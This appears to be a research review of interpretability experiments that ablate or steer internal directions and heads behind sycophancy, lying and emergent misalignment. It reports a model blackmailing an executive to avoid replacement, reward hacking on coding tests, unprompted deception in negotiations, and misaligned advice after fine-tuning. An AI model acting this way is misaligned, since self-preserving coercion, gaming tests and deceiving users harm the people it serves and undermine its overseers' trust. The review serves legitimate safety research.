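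The effect also has the opposite sign in Qwen3-8B, where silencing the shared heads cut sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The rate started at 100%, so it could only fall, but silencing other heads with matching output weights had almost no effect on the model's preference, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Pandey suggests that the sign depends on the balance of forces in each model before the edit. Qwen3-8B looks like the exception, since the preference moved the same way as in Gemma-2-2B in five of the six models with this comparison, including Llama-3.3-70B.

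Qwen3-8B's unchanged accuracy is not evidence about whether the heads matter for judging truth, though Pandey counts it as knowledge preserved. The model scored 50% both before and after ablation, but half the statements were true, so a model that answered "True" every time would also score 50%. Qwen3-8B may be doing something close to that, since it also agrees with every wrong user. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B provide better evidence. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

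### Weaker results at 70 billion parameters

Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect in the largest models tested this way. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B (confidence interval −10 to +17) and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey attributes the Llama-3.1-70B result to redundancy, since the 57 shared heads are only about 1% of the total and other heads may serve the same function. Research on self-repair makes this plausible, but the replacement would also have no clear effect if the shared heads were unimportant.

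For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey instead argues that the low starting rate of 3.5% left little room for change. This explanation doesn't work, because removal was expected to *raise* sycophancy, and the rate had plenty of room to rise. Ablating the direction in the same model raised it by 27 points.

The paper's terminology makes these results harder to follow. It groups mean ablation, directional ablation and activation patching together as evidence that the heads are causally "sufficient", but the first two are removals. When removing a direction makes a model agree with more errors, this shows that the model needed the direction to resist those errors, not that the direction can produce sycophancy.

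Two of the experiments bear on sufficiency. In the first, copying the shared heads' outputs from clean prompts restored about 13% of the difference between clean and corrupted prompts in each Llama model. Random heads restored almost none of it, so the shared heads matter, but most of the difference must come from other parts of the model. In the second, Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy to 58%, above the intact model's 32%, and restoring one head in Phi-4 raised it from 1% to 41%.

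These restoration results conflict with the idea that the heads only help the model resist. But a model without attention can't move information between tokens, so its preference between "yes" and "no" may have little to do with the user's claim. We learn more about what the heads normally do by silencing a few of them in an otherwise intact model.

Pandey also read off the model's preferred answer at every layer to look for the point where it overrides its own judgement. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between cases where the model corrected the user and cases where it gave in was widest at layer 19 of 26, then shrank by more than half. Pandey interprets this as the model detecting the error, then overriding its judgement in later layers. But if the override came late, the two kinds of case should look alike at first and then diverge. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was widest at the last layer, which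 fits a late override better.

### Opinions and retraining

When a user stated a view on a question with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads responded but wrote in a different direction. The cosine similarity between this direction and the one for factual errors was below 0.14 in absolute value in every model tested. By contrast, the most important heads wrote in fairly similar directions for sycophancy and for false statements, with average cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.81.

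Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. It lowered the agreement rate by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B but shifted Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreeing. A direction taken from factual disputes may therefore not affect whether an assistant flatters its user's tastes, even though the same heads are active in both cases.

The two tasks also still share most of their top heads after training that reduces sycophancy. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but updated the post-training, and sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. The tasks shared 57 of their top 72 heads before the update and 51 after. Pandey then trained two smaller models on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that corrected the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on sycophancy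 prompts still recognised false statements about as well as before. Its detection score went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

If the heads register errors, it is good that this training leaves them in place, because an assistant needs to notice a mistake in order to correct it. Pandey describes the training as masking the circuit without removing it, which suggests instead that the sycophancy remains and could return. Ablation raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the model before Meta's update and by 27 points in the one after it, which fits the idea that the heads register errors. Sycophancy had more room to rise in the newer model, but as a share of the cases where each model had not been sycophantic before ablation, the effect still grew from about 17% to 28%. The newer model may depend more on the error signal because it now acts on that signal more often.

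### Silencing heads in a model told to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie in answer to simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They then silenced its attention heads one after another, each time choosing the head that most reduced lying. With 12 of its 1,024 heads silenced, the model gave false answers no more often than when it had not been told to lie, which is the result one might have expected from Pandey. With 20 silenced, a model that had described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans correctly called him the founder of Amazon.

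Huan and colleagues chose the heads for this effect, so some reduction in lying was guaranteed, though strikingly few heads were enough. Their result probably differs from Pandey's because the two studies found heads with different functions. Pandey's ranking picks out heads whose output depends on whether a claim is true. The search by Huan and colleagues would pick out any head whose removal stops the model from lying, including one that carries the instruction to lie.

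Their other experiments support this. Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Around layers 11 and 12, attention heads at these tokens attend to words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt, and around layer 13 attention at the final token retrieves the result. Blocking either step disrupted the lie. The heads may therefore be a precondition for lying, much like the opinion heads in sycophancy. A useful test would be whether the model still follows other unusual instructions, such as to answer in rhyme, when these heads are silenced. If it doesn't, the heads carry instructions in general.

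### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a direction instead of heads. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether statements about cities, animals, inventors and similar subjects were true or false. At layer 20, a direction from earlier research separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.98. Removing the direction at that layer changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

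To find out which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature lined up with the truth direction, which shows what the probe reads. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time:

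| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the shared features changed two thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. Removing the probe's own top features changed about half as many answers as removing the shared ones, even though it took away more than twice as much of the activation and moved the probe's reading over three times as far. A feature can therefore have a large effect on a lie detector but little effect on whether the model lies, so the detector's reading is a poor guide to which features to remove.

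However, the difference is one of degree. When the researchers chose features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. This comparison is more informative than the random control, which is weaker than it looks because most autoencoder features are inactive on any given token and removing an inactive feature does nothing.

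How features are chosen also matters. A third method picked the features that contribute most to the probe's reading, taking into account how strongly they activate, and intervening on them changed 17.6% of answers. So a probe can help find features that the model uses, as long as the method checks that they are active and doesn't rely only on the angle between two vectors.

None of this made the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers were still nearly three times as likely to change as "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The features seem to have supplied evidence that a statement is true. Without that evidence,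 the model called more true statements false, as it had been instructed to do.

This agrees with the Gemma-2-2B result. In both cases researchers removed something that tracks truth, and the model's answers moved away from the truth. A model may well need a truth direction to lie, since a deliberate liar has to know what to avoid saying, but it also needs one to answer honestly. So we can't expect removing that direction to turn a lie into an honest answer.

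### Deception without an instruction

In all of these experiments on lying, the prompts asked the model to lie. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) studied four reasoning models in five situations where deception would benefit the model but nobody asks for it. In one, the model plays a card game that rewards bluffing. In others, it sells a used car with known defects or negotiates a salary when its outside offer is weaker than it might claim.

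They first located the sentence at which a model commits to deception. They cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one more sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as the point of commitment. At each such point, they took an honest sentence that the model had written from the same beginning and copied the activations of selected attention heads from it into the run with the deceptive sentence.

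The heads in each model were chosen using only the card game and made up between 0.8% and 8.3% of all heads. Patching them made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the four other situations, measured as the average probability per word. Patching random heads usually changed the probability by less than 15%. Patching in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also reduced it less than patching in activations from honest sentences.

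The transfer from a card game to selling cars is impressive because the two share so little wording. But the experiment measures the probability of one particular sentence, and patching in activations from a different sentence should make the original wording less likely whatever the topic. The control with other deceptive sentences only partly addresses this, because those sentences came from different situations and were not competing continuations of the same scene. A stricter control would patch in activations from a second deceptive sentence that continues the same opening.

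Merrill and Srivastava measured behaviour in a steering test on one 7-billion-parameter model. They added an honesty direction at the selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens, and the share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this drop as a lower bound, because the model could switch back to deceiving once the steering stopped. The test doesn't show that the model needs these heads to deceive. The labels are also imperfect, since any advice that lengthens the route in a maze game counts as deceptive, and a model might give bad directions by mistake.

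### A direction that detects lies but does not control them

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found a direction that seemed useful only for detecting lies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. Nyoma then computed the average difference between lying and honest activations. Adding this difference while the model answered honestly did not produce a plausible lie for any of eight facts, and subtracting it while the model lied did not restore the truth for any of eight.

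Nyoma would have reached the opposite conclusion by counting any answer that omitted the correct word as a success. Adding the direction would then have succeeded on all eight facts. But the model answered with odd words, such as "Snowfall" instead of Everest and "Harmony" instead of Mercury, which don't look like attempts to deceive.

They do look like fiction, and the prompts may explain why. Nyoma got the lies by inviting the model to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The direction could mostly represent being in a made-up story, which would make it a direction for depiction. A second direction, from prompts that asked the model to bluff, worked no better, so fiction can't be the whole explanation.

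An experiment in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) seems to point the other way. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so researchers can trace how one feature feeds into another. Lim, Leow and Chia gave Qwen3-4B a random string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and had a user ask for it. They called a reply deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. When they suppressed two features, which they had labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", the model revealed the string in every case where its reply had been deceptive.

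The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Nyoma | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
| Test set | 8 facts | 100 prompts |
| Deceptive behaviour | Stating something false | Not revealing a string, as instructed |
| How they chose the target | It differed between lies and honest answers | Steering it had already changed an answer |
| Edit | Add or subtract one vector | Subtract five times the feature's own activation |

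The difference in how the two studies chose their targets probably explains much of the contrast. Nyoma's direction only had to distinguish lies from honest answers. Lim and colleagues kept a feature only if steering it had changed at least one reply, which left 112 features. They then tested the most common ones on the same kind of prompt, so an effect is unsurprising. Suppressing other pairs from their ten most common features also made 45.8% of deceptive replies reveal the string, on average. They compared the most effective pair with 28 others, all related to concealment or negation, and never with unrelated features.

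Lying about a capital city is also harder than revealing the string, because the model has to find a false but believable answer rather than just repeat something from its prompt. An edit that merely disrupts secrecy could easily make the model reveal the string. There is some evidence of this. When Lim and colleagues *strengthened* the ten features, which should have made the model more secretive, half of its deceptive replies revealed the string.

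Neither experiment tests removal. Nyoma steered with a fixed vector, and the other experiment subtracted five times a feature's activation, which takes an activation of 2 to −8 instead of to zero. Nyoma also projected a direction out of a small GPT-2 model trained to lie in response to a trigger word. In a very small test of 20 questions, the average number of correct answers rose modestly, from 7.7 to 10.0, the same gain as from steering.

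The features in the transcoder study may also represent the instruction. Their labels include "secret", "hidden" and "data privacy", and the prompts include an instruction to keep something hidden. Suppressing these features might stop the model from representing the string as a secret. Revealing it would then be no more honest than answering any other question. Keeping a secret is also different from lying, since a model can openly decline to share it. A better test would be to set the features to zero and then ask the model whether it had received any instructions about the string.

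Nyoma's failure to induce lies doesn't hold for larger models either. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) built a vector for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from prompts that threatened it with deletion if it told the truth. When they then told the model only that it could choose to lie or be honest, it never lied without the vector but lied 40% of the time with the vector added at 17 layers. A confused model could also get these yes-or-no questions wrong, but in one example the model's written reasoning contains the true answer followed by a decision to lie. Nyoma tested only eight facts, so that result can't rule out a success rate of up to about 30%. It is best read as a warning that a direction that detects lies very well may be poor at controlling them, not as evidence that no direction controls lying.

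### Regrowth after retraining

The effect of a removal may not last if the model is trained further. *Cyclic Ablation* repeatedly removed up to 50 features at a time from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters, and then trained it on false statements. The deception score dropped after each removal but recovered during the training, often to a higher level than before. The paper concludes that deception is spread through the network and that the model develops new ways to produce it.

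But the score measures how strongly features respond to deceptive statements, not how often the model lies, and the calculation sets features that have already been removed to zero. A drop after each removal was therefore close to automatic. The recovery shows that other features had come to respond more strongly to false statements, which is what training on false statements should do. The score can't show whether the model produced just as many falsehoods immediately after the removal or none at all.

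Regrowth would not be evidence against necessity even if researchers counted lies directly. Suppose a model lies only by using one direction, and removing that direction stops the lying. If someone then trains the model on a thousand lies, it will probably learn to lie again through a different direction, but the first direction was still necessary for lying in the original network. The same training could teach a model that had never lied to do so, so the recovery might not depend on anything that remained after the removal.

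Regrowth matters for safety because ablation gives little protection if later training rewards the behaviour. It also makes repeated tests harder to interpret. The first attempt at the experiment blocked the same numbered features throughout, and perplexity rose as high as 120 after a single round of training. According to the study, this happened because training had changed the model's internal representations so much that the old features no longer meant the same thing.

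In the final version, perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, mostly during the training on false statements. The study lists the lack of a comparison with random features as a limitation. Putting a copy of the model through the same training with nothing removed would show how much of the damage came from the training. Counting false answers just after each removal would show whether the model had needed the features.

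## Does a direction found in one setting matter when it is removed in another?

The experiments on sycophancy and lying mostly removed a direction in the same kind of conversation where researchers had found it. A more informative test would find a direction in stories and remove it while the assistant talks with a user. If the assistant then behaved differently, its behavior would depend on a direction the model also uses for fictional characters. However, researchers have mostly added or subtracted such directions rather than removing them entirely. The clearest attempts to remove a direction in a new setting involve pairs of fine-tuned models, and the results depend on the training data.

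### Emotion vectors from short stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies, because these had sometimes affected the readings.

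The resulting vectors are also active in conversations with users. When a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a life-threatening dose, the "terrified" vector is more active just before the reply than when the user says they took 1,000 mg. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the mood of the text doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, then added an emotion vector on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had chosen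 one of those activities over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its natural activation had predicted the model's preferences. This makes it less likely that the effect came merely from adding a large vector, though each one was half as long as a typical activation. But because the vectors were added to the description of an activity, they may have made the model treat the activity itself as pleasant or hostile. Similarly, a person can prefer a party described as blissful without feeling bliss.

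Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes two experiments on misbehaviour. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant who learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such cases, though the released version rarely does. In the other, the model faces programming tasks that it can't complete honestly but can pass by exploiting the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. The interventions either added a vector or reduced it:

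| Vector | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Added | More blackmail and more reward hacking |
| Calm | Added | Less of both |
| Calm | Subtracted | Extreme threats in the blackmail scenario; more reward hacking, with emotional outbursts |
| Nervous | Reduced | More blackmail |
| Anger | Added moderately | More blackmail |
| Anger | Added strongly | The model tells the whole company about the affair and so loses its leverage |

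Sofroniew and colleagues also report that suppressing vectors for positive emotions such as "loving" and "happy" reduces sycophancy but makes the model harsher, as one would expect if subtraction had pushed the model past neutral. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took directions from 211,000 texts labelled by emotion and found that steering along them could raise or lower both refusal and sycophancy.

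None of the changes in the table sets a vector to zero or to its normal level, so they don't show whether the model needs the "desperate" vector to blackmail anyone. Adding "calm" reduces blackmail, but it might do so whatever caused the blackmail. A removal test could hold "desperate" at its average level from a version of the same office scenario without the threat of replacement, then count how often the model still blackmails someone.

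The choice of which tokens to ablate at would matter. The "desperate" vector is active on the executive's own desperate emails, and again when Alex reasons that only seven minutes remain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors generally track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, not one speaker's lasting mood. Their values just before a reply correlate with the reply's emotion at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for their values at the end of the user's message. Ablating "desperate" everywhere could therefore stop the model from recognising the fear that makes the executive's affair useful for blackmail. Ablating it only while the assistant writes would come closer to testing whether the model needs the vector to act out desperation, although attention heads could still copy the signal from the emails.

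The test should also count threats and cheating, not emotional language. Adding "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed.

### The toxic persona feature

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model that OpenAI's researchers trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

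The researchers compared sparse autoencoder features before and after such training. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered with each, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

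Subtracting the feature is closer to a necessity test than adding "calm" is, because it starts with misbehaviour and reduces the suspected cause. But the researchers subtracted as much as they could while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less, which may have taken the feature well below its level in the original GPT-4o. Lowering it only to that level would show whether the misbehaviour depended on the feature's increase.

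When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity showed a smaller but still substantial rise, while the misalignment score was still zero. This makes the feature useful as an early warning. It also shows that the direction can be more active than usual without the model visibly misbehaving, at least on these prompts.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason not to treat successful subtraction as proof that a model needs a direction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they studied four open models and found features that worked much like OpenAI's. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature for harmful jailbreak personas to a well-behaved model made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. But the features best at causing misbehaviour were not reliably good at suppressing it. The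 top features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all three kinds of training data.

Adding quite different features could suppress the misalignment just as well. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought the misalignment rate close to 1%. In the version trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. If adding the uncertainty feature works about as well as subtracting the megalomania feature, the success of the subtraction doesn't show that the model had been using the megalomania feature.

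### Features that affect role-play but not stories

Role-play lies between depiction and enactment. Danilov and colleagues found features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that each give a speaker one of the assistant's habits, such as comforting the user or asking whether the user has any questions. Steering with these features gave the habits to role-played characters but not to characters in stories. The comforting feature was also active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the default assistant and for each of four personas, including a janitor and a talking dog.

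The results were less consistent for features that make a speaker describe itself as an AI. Those at layer 9 did not affect story characters, but the one at layer 17 and the one at layer 22 did. Whether a direction matters in another setting may therefore depend on its layer, even among directions that seem to mean much the same thing.

These results suggest that a direction could affect the assistant and the personas it plays but not the characters it describes. The steering was strong, at twice each feature's peak activation, and between 40% and 72% of random vectors, depending on the layer, also had some consistent effect on the text. But none of the random vectors gave a character the assistant's traits, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the results.

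Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They attribute this to redundancy, because an autoencoder can split one concept into several features and a model can recover the same information from another token. That is plausible, but ablation would also have no effect if the model didn't use the feature. It would be more informative to ablate the comforting feature and its near-duplicates at every token and see whether the assistant and the janitor both stop comforting people.

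### Traits that pass from stories to the assistant

In *Story Imprinting*, the assistant learned task preferences from stories, as well as learning to sabotage rude users. In one set of stories, only body language suggested whether a helpful character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. When asked to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on stories where the characters seemed to like them, 16% after stories where they seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories.

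The assistant also showed a character's habit more often when it resembled that character. In one experiment, when someone told the characters not to do something, helpful ones talked about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows. After training, the assistant talked about bees in about half of conversations and crows in about a tenth. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees.

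One direction may represent the trait in both the character and the assistant, but training could instead have built a new connection between different representations, or the resemblance could depend on many features at once. The study describes the similarity between the model's internal states "without committing to a particular layer or representation". Someone with access to the weights could take a sabotage direction from the original model's activations on the stories, then ablate it in the trained model. If the trained model still gave rude users harmful advice, it would not need that direction to do so. Ablating the direction throughout training would instead test whether it is necessary for the trait to pass from the stories to the assistant.

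Training a model on depictions of bad behaviour doesn't always make it misbehave, even when the training strengthens its misalignment features. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features. Many were about villains, domination and coercion. Training on the raw documents made 21 of 23 features more active, but training on either the raw documents or tidied versions did not reliably produce coherent misbehaviour. The highest rate with tidied documents was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's replies were incoherent.

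GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Gemma 3 models trained on these pairs gave misaligned replies up to 10.4% of the time, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% with the same settings. The subject therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or something about how language models write. The imprinting stories had both advantages, because a language model wrote them and the assistant usually learned them as its own replies to a user. The format can't be essential to every kind of transfer, since a base model trained on stories without it also picked up traits from similar characters.

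### One misalignment direction, or several?

If different kinds of bad training strengthen the same misalignment direction, then removing one misaligned model's direction from another should make the second less misaligned. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued for this kind of convergence in 2025, after finding that models trained on different datasets yielded similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8.

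In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%. Ablating a direction found in another copy of Olmo, which they had trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

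The similarity between directions also depended on the training data. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Format explained part of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as programming examples with the same content, the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original. Across their experiments, changing the format alone cut misalignment by about half.

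Li and colleagues also object to describing emergent misalignment as an evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, misbehaviour was strongest on prompts whose activations were closest to those of the training data (the average correlation between misbehaviour and distance was −0.75). Models told to be evil in a system prompt showed no consistent pattern. A direction taken from instructed role-play may therefore be the wrong one to remove from a model whose misbehaviour came from training.

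Defenders of convergence can reply that the directions did converge among models trained on advice, where much of the original evidence came from. The removal test used only one medical model and one direction from elsewhere. Its three conditions didn't include removing a random direction or the direction from financial advice, and the latter should work if convergence holds. The rate was only 4.48% before removal, so the success of removing the model's own direction rests on a fairly small change.

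They can also argue that the insecure-code direction mixes misalignment with coding style. Suppose one number in a model's residual stream measures villainy and another measures how much a reply sounds like advice. After medical training, misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by (1, 2). After training on insecure code, they differ by (1, −0.5), because the misaligned answers sound less like advice. Both differences contain the same amount of villainy, yet their cosine similarity is zero.

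Ablating the second direction can then make the medical model worse. An activation of (1, 4) has a component of about −0.89 along that direction, because the reply sounds so much like advice. Setting the component to zero means adding 0.89 times the direction, which changes the activation to (1.8, 3.6) and so raises villainy from 1 to 1.8. Nobody has shown that this happened in Olmo, but it could explain why the misalignment rate went up. A shared part is more plausible because OpenAI found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model it examined, including those trained on insecure code.

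This defence narrows the original claim, though. If researchers must first separate the shared part from everything else, a direction taken directly from one misaligned model is not a general remedy for others, and Li and colleagues' result suggests that it can do harm.

### Shared heads

Models may also share the components that produce misbehaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each trained model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activations towards the trained model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five by this measure for all three models.

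They tested necessity by copying the other way. While each trained model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. The percentages are shares of misaligned answers, each based on 144 answers to nine prompts:

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
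| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the fall doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one trained model to another. This restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on how strongly the model favoured a misaligned answer over an aligned one.

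These are good removal results, and they show that the same few heads contribute to misbehaviour after different training. But all three datasets consist of advice, where Li and colleagues also found convergence. The overlap in the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model. Three lightly modified copies of one model would probably yield similar directions from identical text. The fall in misaligned answers doesn't have this problem. Repeating the replacement with a model trained on insecure code would be useful, as would testing whether the repaired models can still write a convincing quack doctor character.

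Another independent researcher tried removing and adding a single direction in an exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The direction was the average difference between the activations of a version trained on bad medical advice and those of the original. Removing it from the trained model raised safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15 and lowered unsafe ones from 12 to 5. The rest were borderline.

Adding the direction to the original model removed its preference for safe answers in multiple-choice questions, but most of the answers it wrote itself were still safe. In the multiple-choice questions, the safe option's average logit lead over the unsafe one fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. A lead of about zero means that the model no longer favours either listed option, not that it will volunteer dangerous advice. When the model wrote its own answers,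 9 out of 15 were safe and 2 were unsafe, compared with 12 safe and 1 unsafe with the random direction.

These counts are only suggestive because they come from 15 questions and one training run. They are consistent with a direction that contributes to the misbehaviour but can't produce much of it alone. In a larger test, removing the direction raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 10 out of 36, while copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised it to 27. Patching's larger effect is partly expected, because replacing 17 whole outputs restores far more of the original model than removing one direction does.
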